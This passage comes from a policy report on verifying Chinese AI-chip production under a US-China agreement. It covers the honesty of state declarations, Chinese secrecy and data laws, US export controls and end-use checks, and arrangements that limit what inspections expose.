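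That record could omit violations nobody has found. An earlier version of the nuclear safeguards also failed seriously, because it concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. State ownership is therefore a manageable problem at a declared fab, where inspectors can count wafers themselves. It is a more serious problem for checking that every fab has been declared, because the state could tell every company that knew of a hidden fab to keep quiet.

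State control can also make verification easier. If Beijing can tell SMIC which customers to serve, it can probably also tell the company to keep scrap wafers and admit inspectors. A government with less influence might sign an agreement in good faith and then spend years in court trying to make its chipmakers comply. State control helps only if Beijing wants to comply, since Beijing could also order a fab to obstruct verification.

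Declarations from privately owned chipmakers would need checking too. Kobe Steel, a listed Japanese company, admitted in 2017 that its staff had falsified quality data on metal sold to hundreds of customers. Private ownership can add parties with opposing interests, such as a rival or a government that gains nothing from the lie. China has some such parties too. Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and would notice if wafers promised to it went elsewhere. But it also depends on officials for its next allocation, so it would have good reason not to tell foreign inspectors.

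### When Beijing has the wrong figures

Beijing may not know what its chipmakers really produce, although the sceptical argument depends on its knowing. Local officials have inflated industrial statistics, and the people behind a fraudulent chip project deceived a district government in Wuhan. Large state companies can also mislead their owners. In 2023 the Ministry of Finance fined Deloitte's Chinese firm about 212 million yuan over its audits of Huarong, a financial company in which the ministry had been the majority shareholder.

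CXMT's history shows that a government can hold a major stake in a chipmaker without routinely receiving information about its operations. Until November 2020, Hefei controlled the company, and CXMT's finance staff had to report its spending to the city's investment companies every week. City representatives also took part in purchasing. After the partnership became the largest shareholder, the city remained a major investor, but CXMT stopped sending it everyday business decisions for approval, and the reporting rules for state firms no longer applied.

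Beijing probably has better figures for SMIC's advanced lines. If officials allocate wafers among designers, they need to know roughly how many wafers the lines produce. An inspector could ask for the allocation records and compare them with the declaration. A large difference would need explaining, although plans and actual output seldom match exactly.

A declaration is dishonest if the officials who approve it know it is wrong. If they believe a false number from a company, the state has made an honest error, even though someone at the company lied. Chips are missing from the declaration in both cases, but the remedies differ because a deceived government may help inspectors find the plant's true output, while a government that ordered the lie will try to stop them.

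The size and direction of an error give some indication of whether it was deliberate. If a ministry copied SMIC's 8-inch equivalents into a column for 12-inch wafers, the result would be exactly 2.25 times the true figure, and inspectors could trace and correct the mistake. Errors that always favour the state, or that return after inspectors point them out, look more deliberate. None of these signs is conclusive, because a local government may have the same motive as Beijing to hide output.

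An agreement could encourage honest corrections by waiving penalties for errors that a state reports before inspectors ask about them. Without that deadline, a state could understate its production and correct the figure only when it was about to be caught.

### China's record under other agreements

China has made declarations under several international schemes, with very different levels of checking.

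In 1997 China and eight other countries agreed to voluntary guidelines for publishing their civil plutonium stocks each year through the IAEA, which circulates the figures without verifying them. China reported 40.9 kilograms of separated plutonium for the end of 2016. By the end of 2024 it had published no figure for any later year, although it was building new reprocessing plants and fast reactors that could greatly increase its stock. This shows that China was willing to stop reporting when the subject became more sensitive and no binding rule prevented it, but it isn't evidence that the earlier figures were false.

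The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. China joined when it took effect in 1997 and declared former weapons production facilities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, verified what had happened to them. The inspectors have since visited Chinese industrial plants hundreds of times to check that the chemicals and activities there match China's declarations. This is the best evidence that China can accept foreign inspectors in a commercially sensitive industry.

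Inspections are weaker evidence that China's chemical declarations are complete, because inspectors normally visit declared sites. By the end of 2024, no country had ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site. The US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses. This accusation comes from a rival government rather than from the inspectors.

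China's subsidy reports to the World Trade Organization (WTO) were late and incomplete. China joined in December 2001 but did not file its first subsidy notification until April 2006, and that notification covered only central government programmes. In October 2011 the United States submitted a list of about 200 Chinese programmes that it said China had failed to report. China first notified subsidies from provincial and local governments in July 2016. Other WTO members can question a notification in committee, but no inspectors visit ministries or companies to check it.

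China's long omission of local subsidies is especially relevant to chips, because cities and provinces finance so many fabs. But an omission can also come from a dispute over definitions. WTO rules do not treat a government's purchase of shares as a subsidy if a private investor would have made the same investment, and China could argue that this exempts Hefei's profitable stake in CXMT. A chipmaker could similarly argue that a fab it left out of a declaration was not "advanced".

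China's reporting on chemical plants, plutonium and subsidies was most reliable where a binding treaty gave inspectors access. Three cases can't prove that inspections caused the difference, since each subject is sensitive for different reasons, but they suggest that a voluntary declaration without inspections is a poor model for chips.

### Which evidence is independent

A useful test is whether one order from Beijing could change the evidence.

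| Evidence | Could one order change it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a ministry or the statistics bureau | Yes | Repeats the state's own figure |
| Receipts from Huawei or a Chinese packaging firm | Yes | The government can direct both sides of the sale |
| Chinese audit of a chipmaker | Probably | Follows money, not dies |
| Outside estimate based on Chinese companies' plans | Partly | The plans may be exaggerated |
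| Sales and service records of foreign suppliers | No, if the records are abroad | The suppliers want to keep Chinese customers |
| Teardown of a chip bought on the open market | No | Cannot show how many exist |
| Wafers that inspectors choose and count | No, if they control the sample | Covers only places they can enter |
| Foreign intelligence | No | The accusing government may be biased or wrong |

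Evidence from inside China is still useful. Questions from the Shanghai exchange led CXMT to disclose how voting power was divided within its largest shareholder. Domestic records can also expose a company that is deceiving Beijing, and they can make a state-directed lie harder to maintain because more documents have to match. But matching Chinese records would not be independent confirmations, because the state could coordinate them.

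Different pieces of foreign evidence can also come from the same source, as some estimates of Ascend output may. Baker notes that the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear sites. A chip inspectorate would probably need such tips too, and should treat them as reasons to visit a site, not as proof of what the site makes.

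## How Chinese secrecy, data and counter-espionage laws restrict disclosure

Most of the records an inspector would want are inside China, where the State Secrets Law, the Data Security Law and the Counter-Espionage Law limit who may hand them over. None of these laws mentions wafers or chips. Whether they cover a fab's output depends on official lists, some of them unpublished, and on how officials interpret phrases such as "national security or interests".

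### What each law covers

The State Secrets Law covers matters that affect national security and interests, that officials have classified by a set procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time. It lists seven categories, including secret matters in science and technology and in economic and social development (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). According to *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024), the 2024 revision kept the original, already broad definition. The national secrecy administration draws up more detailed lists, alone or with other central bodies, but is required to publish them only "within the relevant scope". An outsider may therefore be unable to find out whether these lists include monthly wafer starts.

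Central and provincial bodies can classify information at any of three levels, and city governments can use the lower two. All of them can authorise other organisations to do the same. Article 36 also covers data that becomes secret only when combined, so a national declaration could be secret even if none of the plant figures in it were.

Article 64 adds "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would cause some harm if disclosed. Under the State Council's implementing regulation, in force since September 2024, each central ministry defines them for its own industry. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* doubts that the revision was meant to increase the risks for companies.

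The Data Security Law applies to any record of information, electronic or not. It requires ministries and regions to draw up catalogues of "important data", and stricter rules protect "core" data on national security and the lifelines of the economy (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). CISTEC (2024), a Japanese research centre on trade controls, reported that a new national standard counts data on export-controlled technology as important. That could include a process recipe, but whether it includes a wafer count is less clear.

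The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, is the vaguest of the three. In China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), Article 4 covers state secrets, intelligence and "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Pillsbury, a law firm, concludes that information in this last category now has the same protection as state secrets. But nobody has to classify it first. In a possible criminal case, the secrecy administration decides whether something is a state secret or intelligence. The law does not say who decides whether other data relate to national security, so the state security officers investigating the case probably make the first judgement.

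| Law | Who decides what it covers | Approval needed to send data abroad | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Authorised officials, with the secrecy administration settling disputes | An official review and a confidentiality agreement | Disciplinary action, confiscation of gains, prosecution |
| Data Security Law | Ministries and regions, through their catalogues | A security assessment for important data; official approval before giving any data to foreign courts or law enforcement | Up to 5 million yuan for an unapproved transfer to those bodies, up to 10 million for endangering the state by breaking core-data rules, prosecution |
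| Counter-Espionage Law | State security officers, with the secrecy administration ruling on secrets and intelligence | No procedure of its own | For minor cases, up to 15 days' detention and usually a fine of up to 50,000 yuan; otherwise prosecution |

The heaviest penalty is in Article 111 of the Criminal Law. Someone who illegally provides state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally faces five to ten years in prison, and life in especially serious cases.

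The 2010 version of the State Secrets Law named the bodies that could approve giving secrets to foreigners. The 2024 version refers only to "relevant state provisions". In *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, Morrison Foerster expected new rules on such approvals, perhaps modelled on those for data exports.

Later changes have done little to clarify what a fab may disclose. Under a State Council regulation on network data that took effect in January 2025, a company need not seek a security assessment for data that no authority has identified to it, or publicly listed, as important. That helps a company whose wafer counts have not been identified or listed this way, but it does not override the secrecy and counter-espionage laws. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation of the law as amended that October, describes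 the most notable additions as provisions on AI. The State Secrets Law had not changed again by March 2026, when the Japanese trade organisation JETRO last updated its translation.

### One record, three people

SMIC already publishes its total capacity and utilisation, so Chinese law evidently allows some disclosure of production data. It is unclear whether the law also allows a fab to disclose a figure for one advanced line, such as a record showing that it started 10,000 wafers in October.

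Suppose a Chinese engineer at the fab copies the record and gives it to a foreign inspector without permission. If the fab has classified the record, the State Secrets Law clearly applies. If it hasn't, the Counter-Espionage Law may still apply, because output from an advanced line arguably relates to national security. Article 4 of that law covers providing data "illegally" but does not define when providing unclassified data is illegal. The engineer would have to answer state security investigators truthfully, and they could stop the engineer from leaving China. Colleagues who discover espionage must report it.

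Anyone who talks to a journalist, as the sources for reports on Huali's 7-nanometre project did, faces the same risks. An agreement that relied on such leaks would require others to take those risks too.

The company's lawyer has to decide whether the fab may officially release the record. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without approval. An American official investigating export violations would probably count as law enforcement. An inspector from an international body might not, since the body would not belong to any one country. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) raised the possibility that the article also covers foreign parties gathering evidence for civil disputes.

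The lawyer could ask the secrecy administration for a ruling, but the State Secrets Law gives this right to state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. It is unclear whether a private company that has never handled any could use it. Refusing to release the record is the safest choice, because a wrongful disclosure can lead to prison, while officials can discipline people for classifying too much only if the consequences are serious.

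All three laws can also apply to a foreign inspector. The secrecy law bars anyone from illegally obtaining or holding a classified document, or taking one out of China without approval. China Daily's text of the Counter-Espionage Law allows the authorities to expel a foreigner who breaks it, and to bar a deported foreigner from returning for ten years. The Data Security Law also covers handling data abroad in a way that harms China's national security, so an inspector could in principle break it by analysing the production figures at home. None of the three laws exempts treaty inspectors, though immunity under a treaty could protect them.

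### The ban on giving data to TechInsights

China can also restrict disclosure to named recipients, whether or not the information is secret. On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry put 14 foreign entities on its unreliable entity list, including the teardown firm TechInsights. According to China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the listed entities may not trade with China or make new investments there, and organisations and individuals in China are banned from business with them, "particularly the transmission of data and provision of sensitive information".

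The third ban was unusual because earlier listings had centred on trade and investment, according to CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025). The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused the group of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, but did not specify which accusations applied to which firm. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) points to TechInsights' role in exposing Huawei's reliance on foreign components.

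Bargaining may have mattered too. China announced new rare-earth controls the same day, and an analyst in Ji and Ma's *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs* said the move could be a way to gain leverage before a meeting between Xi and Trump. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that China has reversed other listings, ending its measures against six American firms listed in April 2025 and suspending those against another 11 for a year from that November. TechInsights was in neither group, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce's addition to Unreliable Entity List including Exelis and TechInsights* (2025) records TechInsights' listing as in force.

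The ban stops a Chinese cloud company from selling TechInsights an accelerator card, and a Chinese engineer from explaining what is on it. It also cuts the firm off from Chinese customers and contacts, who may have supplied market information that examining chips cannot provide. A laboratory in Canada can still open a Huawei phone that someone else has bought. TechInsights identified N+3 in a Huawei phone two months after the listing.

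Accelerators sold only to Chinese data centres are a harder case, because almost every possible seller is in China. The ban could also affect an official inspection. If inspectors wanted TechInsights to examine dies they had collected at a fab, the fab could cite the listing as a reason not to release them.

### What the state can authorise

All three laws leave room for disclosure that the state has approved. The State Secrets Law lets the body that classified something, or its superior, declassify it early. It also allows secrets to be given to foreigners after a review. The Data Security Law requires officials to handle foreign requests under China's laws and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, providing data is espionage only if it is done illegally, so an employee following an official instruction should not be committing an offence.

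China's secrecy, data and counter-espionage laws restrict people who disclose information without permission. Beijing could therefore declare its chip output, or order a fab to open its records, without repealing any of them. But the laws also apply to anyone who might reveal a plant that the declaration left out, so they hinder checks of a declaration's completeness more than checks of its correctness.

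Permission to disclose can also arrive too late to be useful. Under the State Council's regulation, an organisation that is unsure whether an unlisted matter is secret must protect it provisionally and report it within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has another ten working days to decide. A fab could use this procedure to withhold a record from inspectors for four weeks, long enough to alter the matching machine logs. An inspection at two hours' notice would achieve little if every disputed record needed its own approval.

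### Has China opened protected records before?

American inspectors have examined Chinese audit papers, so Chinese secrecy law does not make verification impossible. China refused them access for years, partly on secrecy grounds. Its Securities Law still bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in mainland China, and companies from sending securities documents abroad without official consent. In 2020 the United States passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors could not check its auditor for three years in a row, and it later cut the period to two years.

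On 26 August 2022 the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side, see complete audit papers and interview the auditors' staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive items, such as personal data, but not copy them. China's securities regulator stressed that the papers would pass through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews.

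More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining work by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The access was enough for it to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, which it reported the following May.

Some of the most sensitive companies had already begun to leave. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies announced that they would delist from New York: PetroChina, Sinopec, its subsidiary Sinopec Shanghai Petrochemical, China Life and the aluminium producer Chalco. China Eastern and China Southern Airlines followed in January 2023. The companies cited costs and low trading volumes, but delisting also prevented inspectors from examining their later audits. SMIC had left New York in 2019, before the law passed.

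The agreement shows that Beijing will open protected records when the consequences of refusing are serious enough. It is a weaker precedent for a fab, because the auditors could take their papers to Hong Kong, where the mainland's data and secrecy laws mostly do not apply, while SMIC's production line would have to be inspected on the mainland. A chip agreement also could not let a company avoid inspection by withdrawing, since the plants that withdrew might be the ones that most needed inspecting.

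China's rules for chemical weapons inspections are closer to what a fab would need, because those inspections take place inside working factories on the mainland. China already had a state secrets law when it agreed to the inspections by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. A 1995 State Council regulation requires anyone who produces, trades or uses controlled chemicals to report data to the government and accept official checks, so the government already has figures to declare when international inspectors arrive.

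The convention gives inspectors the right to examine the records they consider relevant, interview plant staff and ask the host to take samples. Inspectors have legal immunity, and their organisation must protect confidential information. However, a government representative attends the interviews, and the convention gives plant staff no immunity. Under these conditions, an employee can confirm a declared plant's output but is unlikely to mention an undeclared plant.

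### What an agreement would need in Chinese law

An agreement on chips would need a Chinese regulation that authorised disclosure in advance. It should list the records that inspectors may see, including lot histories, machine logs and scrap counts, and oblige every relevant company, state-owned or private, to produce them. It should also settle the secrecy status of combined figures, so that nobody could classify a national total after the plants had disclosed their records. If officials disputed a record, inspectors should be able to seal a copy at once, pending a ruling.

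A State Council regulation might not cover every plant, because the Central Military Commission decides what counts as a military secret. Opening a restricted military site also requires separate approval. A fab that labelled one line as military might keep inspectors away from that line while opening the rest of the plant. The commission would have to accept the same access rules, or the agreement would need another way to count chips from military lines.

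Inspectors would also need a protected right to take notes, samples and sealed data out of China without applying each time, and to send dies to a laboratory of their choice, even one on the unreliable entity list. In return, the inspectorate would have to keep China's information confidential. Chinese law could also protect other members' figures, since Lexis China's version of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers secrets that China has promised foreign countries to keep.

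Immunity for staff would be the hardest part to obtain. A regulation could make it lawful to answer inspectors' questions, which should be enough to protect an engineer who discussed a listed record. Protection from prosecution for anything beyond the list would probably need an act of the national legislature, because under China's Legislation Law only a law can set crimes and punishments. The immunity should protect staff from exit bans and dismissal as well as prison, but it should not cover deliberate lies.

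The immunity would be most useful if it also protected an engineer who privately told inspectors about a plant missing from the declaration. Beijing would then have to promise not to punish people for exposing its false statements. It has more reason to refuse this than to refuse inspectors access to a declared fab. Other governments would also have trouble confirming that it kept the promise, because state security officers could detain the engineer on an unrelated charge.

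## Whether export controls and mutual disclosure can coexist

Even if Chinese law let a fab open its records, Beijing would have to consider what Washington might do with them. A truthful declaration would name the plants that make advanced chips. If it were detailed enough to check, it would also list their machines, which would help identify the foreign firms that supply parts and service. The US Commerce Department could then order American companies to stop supplying those plants, as it did in 2023 and 2026 for plants it had identified by other means.

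The technical details could do more damage than the names. Suppose a declared fab has enough scanners for 10,000 wafers a month but enough etching machines for only 6,000. If a tenth of the scanners broke down for lack of parts, output would stay the same, but losing a tenth of the etching machines would cut it to 5,400. An official who had read the declaration would know to block parts for the etching machines.

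A detailed American declaration would carry similar risks. China could learn how quickly each new chip was reaching volume production, who was buying it and which suppliers were limiting its output. It could then aim its own export controls at those suppliers. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments on the May 2026 summit, China had suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals only until November.

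### Why monitoring can prevent a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the general form of this problem. One state may arm, and another may monitor it or respond with a costly action such as war, counter-arming or sanctions. Both would gain from a deal that avoided these costs. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but it can also reveal information that would help the monitoring state in a conflict. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

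Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the arming state has no reason to cheat secretly if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal creates and a caught cheat would lose. G is the gain from succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the programme's cost.

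For illustration, let λ be 0.2, S be 3, G be 10 and k be 0.5. The right-hand side is 1.5, so τ must be at least 0.375. If G rises to 12.5, τ must be at least 0.58. Suppose the monitoring state would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal once τ exceeds 0.5. A deal is then possible when G is 10 but not when G is 12.5, because any monitoring good enough to deter cheating at the higher value would reveal too much.

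Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing else useful, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In their online appendix, they show that the main results also hold when both states can arm, a case closer to a mutual agreement on chips.

### Does the argument fit chipmaking?

Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitored state would keep arming without a deal and that the other state might respond at some loss to itself. China is expanding its advanced fabs, and Washington responds with export controls, which reduce American companies' sales. But in the model a deal prevents conflict, whereas Washington already has its controls and would probably keep most of them under an agreement. Unless the agreement relaxed some of them, China would gain less from it than the arming state does in the model.

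The argument also holds only if a state's own intelligence is too weak to detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that the most successful arms limits between the world wars covered large warships, which rivals could monitor by espionage without inspections. Chips are much harder to count from outside, as the wide range of public estimates of Chinese output shows.

Monitoring must also expose other valuable secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Fissile material comes from a few large, slow plants, but a state can assemble weapons quickly at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see much more to enforce a ban on assembly. Fabs are also large and slow, and most are commercial sites, which should make them easier to inspect. But the production lines that make AI chips also make phone chips, which no agreement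 on AI would aim to restrict. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this as a general dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*, since states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what inspectors ask for. Counts of what leaves the fab reveal little besides volume. A list of machines and their workloads reveals where the fab is vulnerable, and managed access could hide only part of that list.

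The last assumption, that the monitoring state cannot promise to ignore what it learns, fits Washington best. The Commerce Department released new chip controls on 15 November 2026, four days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the US-China dialogue on AI emerged from trade talks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads. The Treasury therefore helps write the controls and would also negotiate over disclosure.

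Congress could make the promise harder to keep by passing the SCALE Act, which the House Select Committee on the CCP supports. The act would limit American chip exports according to China's production capacity, so the United States would use declared output figures directly to set export limits.

The committee also supports the MATCH Act, which would extend controls on the most important chipmaking tools from listed companies to all of China. These stricter controls could make disclosure less harmful to Beijing, because naming a plant would matter less if Washington already blocked those tools throughout the country. But the bill would also forbid servicing American-controlled tools at advanced fabs, and officials would need to know which fabs were advanced to enforce that.

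### What the United States would have to disclose

A declaration limited to plants in the United States would omit most American AI chips. Nvidia designs its processors there, but TSMC makes most of the logic dies in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. Washington could declare what American designers order and receive, or Taiwan could make its own declaration. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as part of China, would probably object to Taiwan declaring output as a separate state. In DigiChina's collection, Feifei Hung of the Asia Society notes that Taiwan has no seat in US-China negotiations that affect it.

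Nvidia's order records could supply some of the missing information, because the company must know how many finished chips it receives. But records detailed enough to trace a batch would also reveal how TSMC divides its scarce packaging capacity among rival customers.

Chipmakers have protected their customers' names more firmly than any other information. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies to report their stocks, delivery times and largest customers for each product. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use compulsory powers if too few companies answered. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix objected that they had to protect their customers' confidence. They submitted data by the November deadline but did not name individual customers. If chipmakers based in friendly countries would not give Washington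 this information, they would be even less willing to let it reach Beijing.

The US government holds some of the relevant data itself. In January 2026 it adopted a licensing system for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the system caps volumes, makes exporters certify their supply and foundry capacity, and requires independent testing in the United States. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule also requires exporters to report some shipments to American-owned operations in five other countries.

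The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the Commerce Department from publishing licence applications and related information unless the secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The secretary could therefore authorise a declaration without a new law, although companies would probably object. The act also protects information the department receives under an international agreement, so the department could withhold Chinese figures from the American public. But congressional committees with jurisdiction over export controls can demand the information, and Beijing would have to assume that members who favour tighter sanctions would see its declaration.

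American rules could also affect the inspectors. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to ship or service items used in advanced chip production in China, or to help others do so, even when no American goods are involved. The rule probably does not cover counting wafers or reading records, but it might cover repairing a counter built into a scanner if officials treated the counter as part of the production equipment.

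Even if the inspector were not American, the equipment could be a problem, because SMIC is on the Entity List and an American-made camera for its scrap store would need an export licence. Washington could solve both problems by issuing a general licence for inspections, which would be much easier than credibly promising not to use the results.

### What US end-use checks have achieved in China

American officials already visit Chinese companies to see whether controlled goods are where the buyers said they would be. These end-use checks are the closest working precedent for inspecting a Chinese fab on behalf of a rival government.

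China's Commerce Ministry is involved before and after a sale. For some licences, the buyer must obtain a statement from the ministry about the end user, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. After the goods arrive, American officials need Chinese approval to visit and must travel under escort. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a law-firm summary of a congressional review, says a check in China must take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, officials have up to five years. If an etching machine shipped to China in January were moved to another fab in September, the period for checking it would already have ended.

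A Commerce Department official said in January 2024 that China had allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before a policy change in October 2022 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)). In February 2022 the department put 33 Chinese parties on its Unverified List because it could not complete checks on them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*). Exporters to a listed firm cannot use licence exceptions and must obtain a signed statement from the buyer, but they can often still sell to it.

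The October 2022 policy added a deadline and a heavier penalty. If the host government blocks a check for 60 days, the Commerce Department starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government blocks it for another 60 days after that, the company moves to the much stricter Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* reports that the department added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List the same day and removed nine. Wilson Sonsini noted that the 31 included the state-owned memory maker YMTC.

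The threat worked quickly. Pan reported in the South China Morning Post the following month that affected Chinese companies were contacting American officials to arrange checks. By December a senior Commerce official had noticed a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). The Commerce Department completed more than 130 checks in China in the policy's first year. It also removed 27 companies from the Unverified List after verifying them (*US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*). The department moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, which served as a warning to others. In September 2024 another American official praised China's cooperation, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export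 controls for technology transfers* (2024).

The policy succeeded because it gave China a reason to open its companies to inspection. A company faced sanctions if its government refused a visit and could escape some restrictions if the visit went well. A production declaration could lead to sanctions, but an agreement on chips could copy this policy by tying penalties to refused access instead of to what a plant makes.

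The same threat would be harder to use against the most important fabs, because SMIC and Huawei are already on the Entity List and have less to lose. Passing a check also would not protect a company from sanctions imposed for reasons other than a blocked visit. In December 2022, for example, the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List, citing a risk that its products would reach Huawei.

End-use checks also verify something simpler than fab inspections would, because an official can confirm that a machine is where the buyer promised without learning how many wafers it processes. More than 130 successful visits show that Beijing will admit officials from the agency that enforces American sanctions, but they give little indication of whether it would let them read a fab's production records.

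### Ways to disclose less

Several arrangements could reduce what a declaration exposes. They differ in how much other governments learn and in who has to trust whom.

| Arrangement | What other governments learn | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| National totals or broad bands | The rough scale of output | Others must accept the state's own arithmetic |
| Third-party inspectorate | Whether inspectors found a discrepancy | Both states must trust the inspectors' secrecy and skill |
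| Sealed declaration | Nothing until the opening date, then everything | Others must accept that violations may come to light late |
| Ban on using declarations for enforcement | The full declaration | The declaring state must trust the promise |
| Relief from controls in return for access | Whatever the deal specifies | Each side must trust the other to keep its part |

Reporting only national totals would keep details of plants, machines and suppliers confidential. If states reported output in bands of 500,000 chips, a state that made 1.01 million accelerators and one that made 1.49 million would both report between 1 and 1.5 million. For chips rated at half an H100 each, the difference is 240,000 H100-equivalents. Narrower bands would reduce the possible difference, but inspectors would still need exact figures for each plant to balance wafer starts against stocks and shipments. National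 totals also conceal little when one company dominates, since China's total for advanced wafers would come close to revealing SMIC's output.

The exact figures could instead go only to an independent inspectorate, which would tell governments whether the accounts balanced. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo recommends this principle for checking AI development. The parties would agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can test, and keep everything else private. At a fab, one such claim might be that finished wafers, scrap and stocks account for every wafer started. Amodo makes verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

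Inspectors would find it hardest to keep a plant's information secret when its accounts did not balance. To persuade governments to act, they would have to show them evidence, including the plant's name and probably some of its records. A government might also place its own agents among the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but its obstruction still looked like evidence of guilt.

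A sealed declaration would let each state withhold its figures at first. The state would add a long random number to its declaration, run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and hand over only the code. When it later opened the file, others could run the same function and check that the codes matched, since any change to the file would produce a different code. The random number would prevent others from guessing the contents by testing likely figures. If the state sealed each plant's entry separately, it could open one without revealing the others.

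Like the encrypted fab records, a sealed declaration would expose later changes but not figures that were false from the start. The delay before it is opened is a more serious problem. The hidden line described earlier, at 5,000 wafers a month, could supply 1.2 million accelerators a year, so 3.6 million could go undiscovered if the declaration stayed sealed for three years. A shorter delay would reduce that number, but the declared plants would probably still be running when the declaration was opened, and Washington could still sanction them.

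Washington could also promise not to use a declaration in any sanctions or licensing decision. Under a similar rule in American criminal law, prosecutors who charge someone the government forced to testify must show that their evidence came from an independent source. The Commerce Department could deposit a sealed list of suspected plants before it received China's declaration. If it later sanctioned a plant missing from that list, it would have to show where else it had learned of the plant.

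The promise would be difficult to enforce, because officials cannot forget what they have read and might look harder for independent evidence. A future Congress could also repeal the ban while keeping the information. Washington would have good reason to object too, because China could declare every advanced fab on the first day, and the Commerce Department would then have to prove it had an independent source before acting against any fab it had not already listed.

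Relief from export controls would give China something in return for the risk. A fab that admitted inspectors might receive spare parts, servicing or certain tools it could not otherwise buy. The danger is that this would help China make more of the chips the agreement was meant to limit, and the tools would keep working if China expelled the inspectors.

Servicing would be safer to offer than new machines, because Washington could withdraw it if the inspections stopped. The House Select Committee on the CCP notes that advanced tools need constant repairs, software updates and replacement parts. But the committee wants to ban this kind of servicing, so the offer would face opposition in Congress. China could also stockpile parts or learn to make them, which would gradually weaken the incentive.

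Finished American chips would probably be a weaker incentive. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it wanted to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In DigiChina's collection, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing had delayed purchases while officials debated whether the chips would increase China's dependence on American technology.

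Combining these arrangements would probably work better than using any one alone. An inspectorate could hold exact figures and publish only broad totals, while Washington offered servicing as long as inspectors had access. This would limit what honest declarations exposed, but both governments would still have to decide what evidence inspectors could release after finding a violation.

### Where US-China talks stood in late 2026

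None of these arrangements is known to be under negotiation. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it lapsed after the American administration changed. Talks resumed in 2026 but did not focus on chip production.

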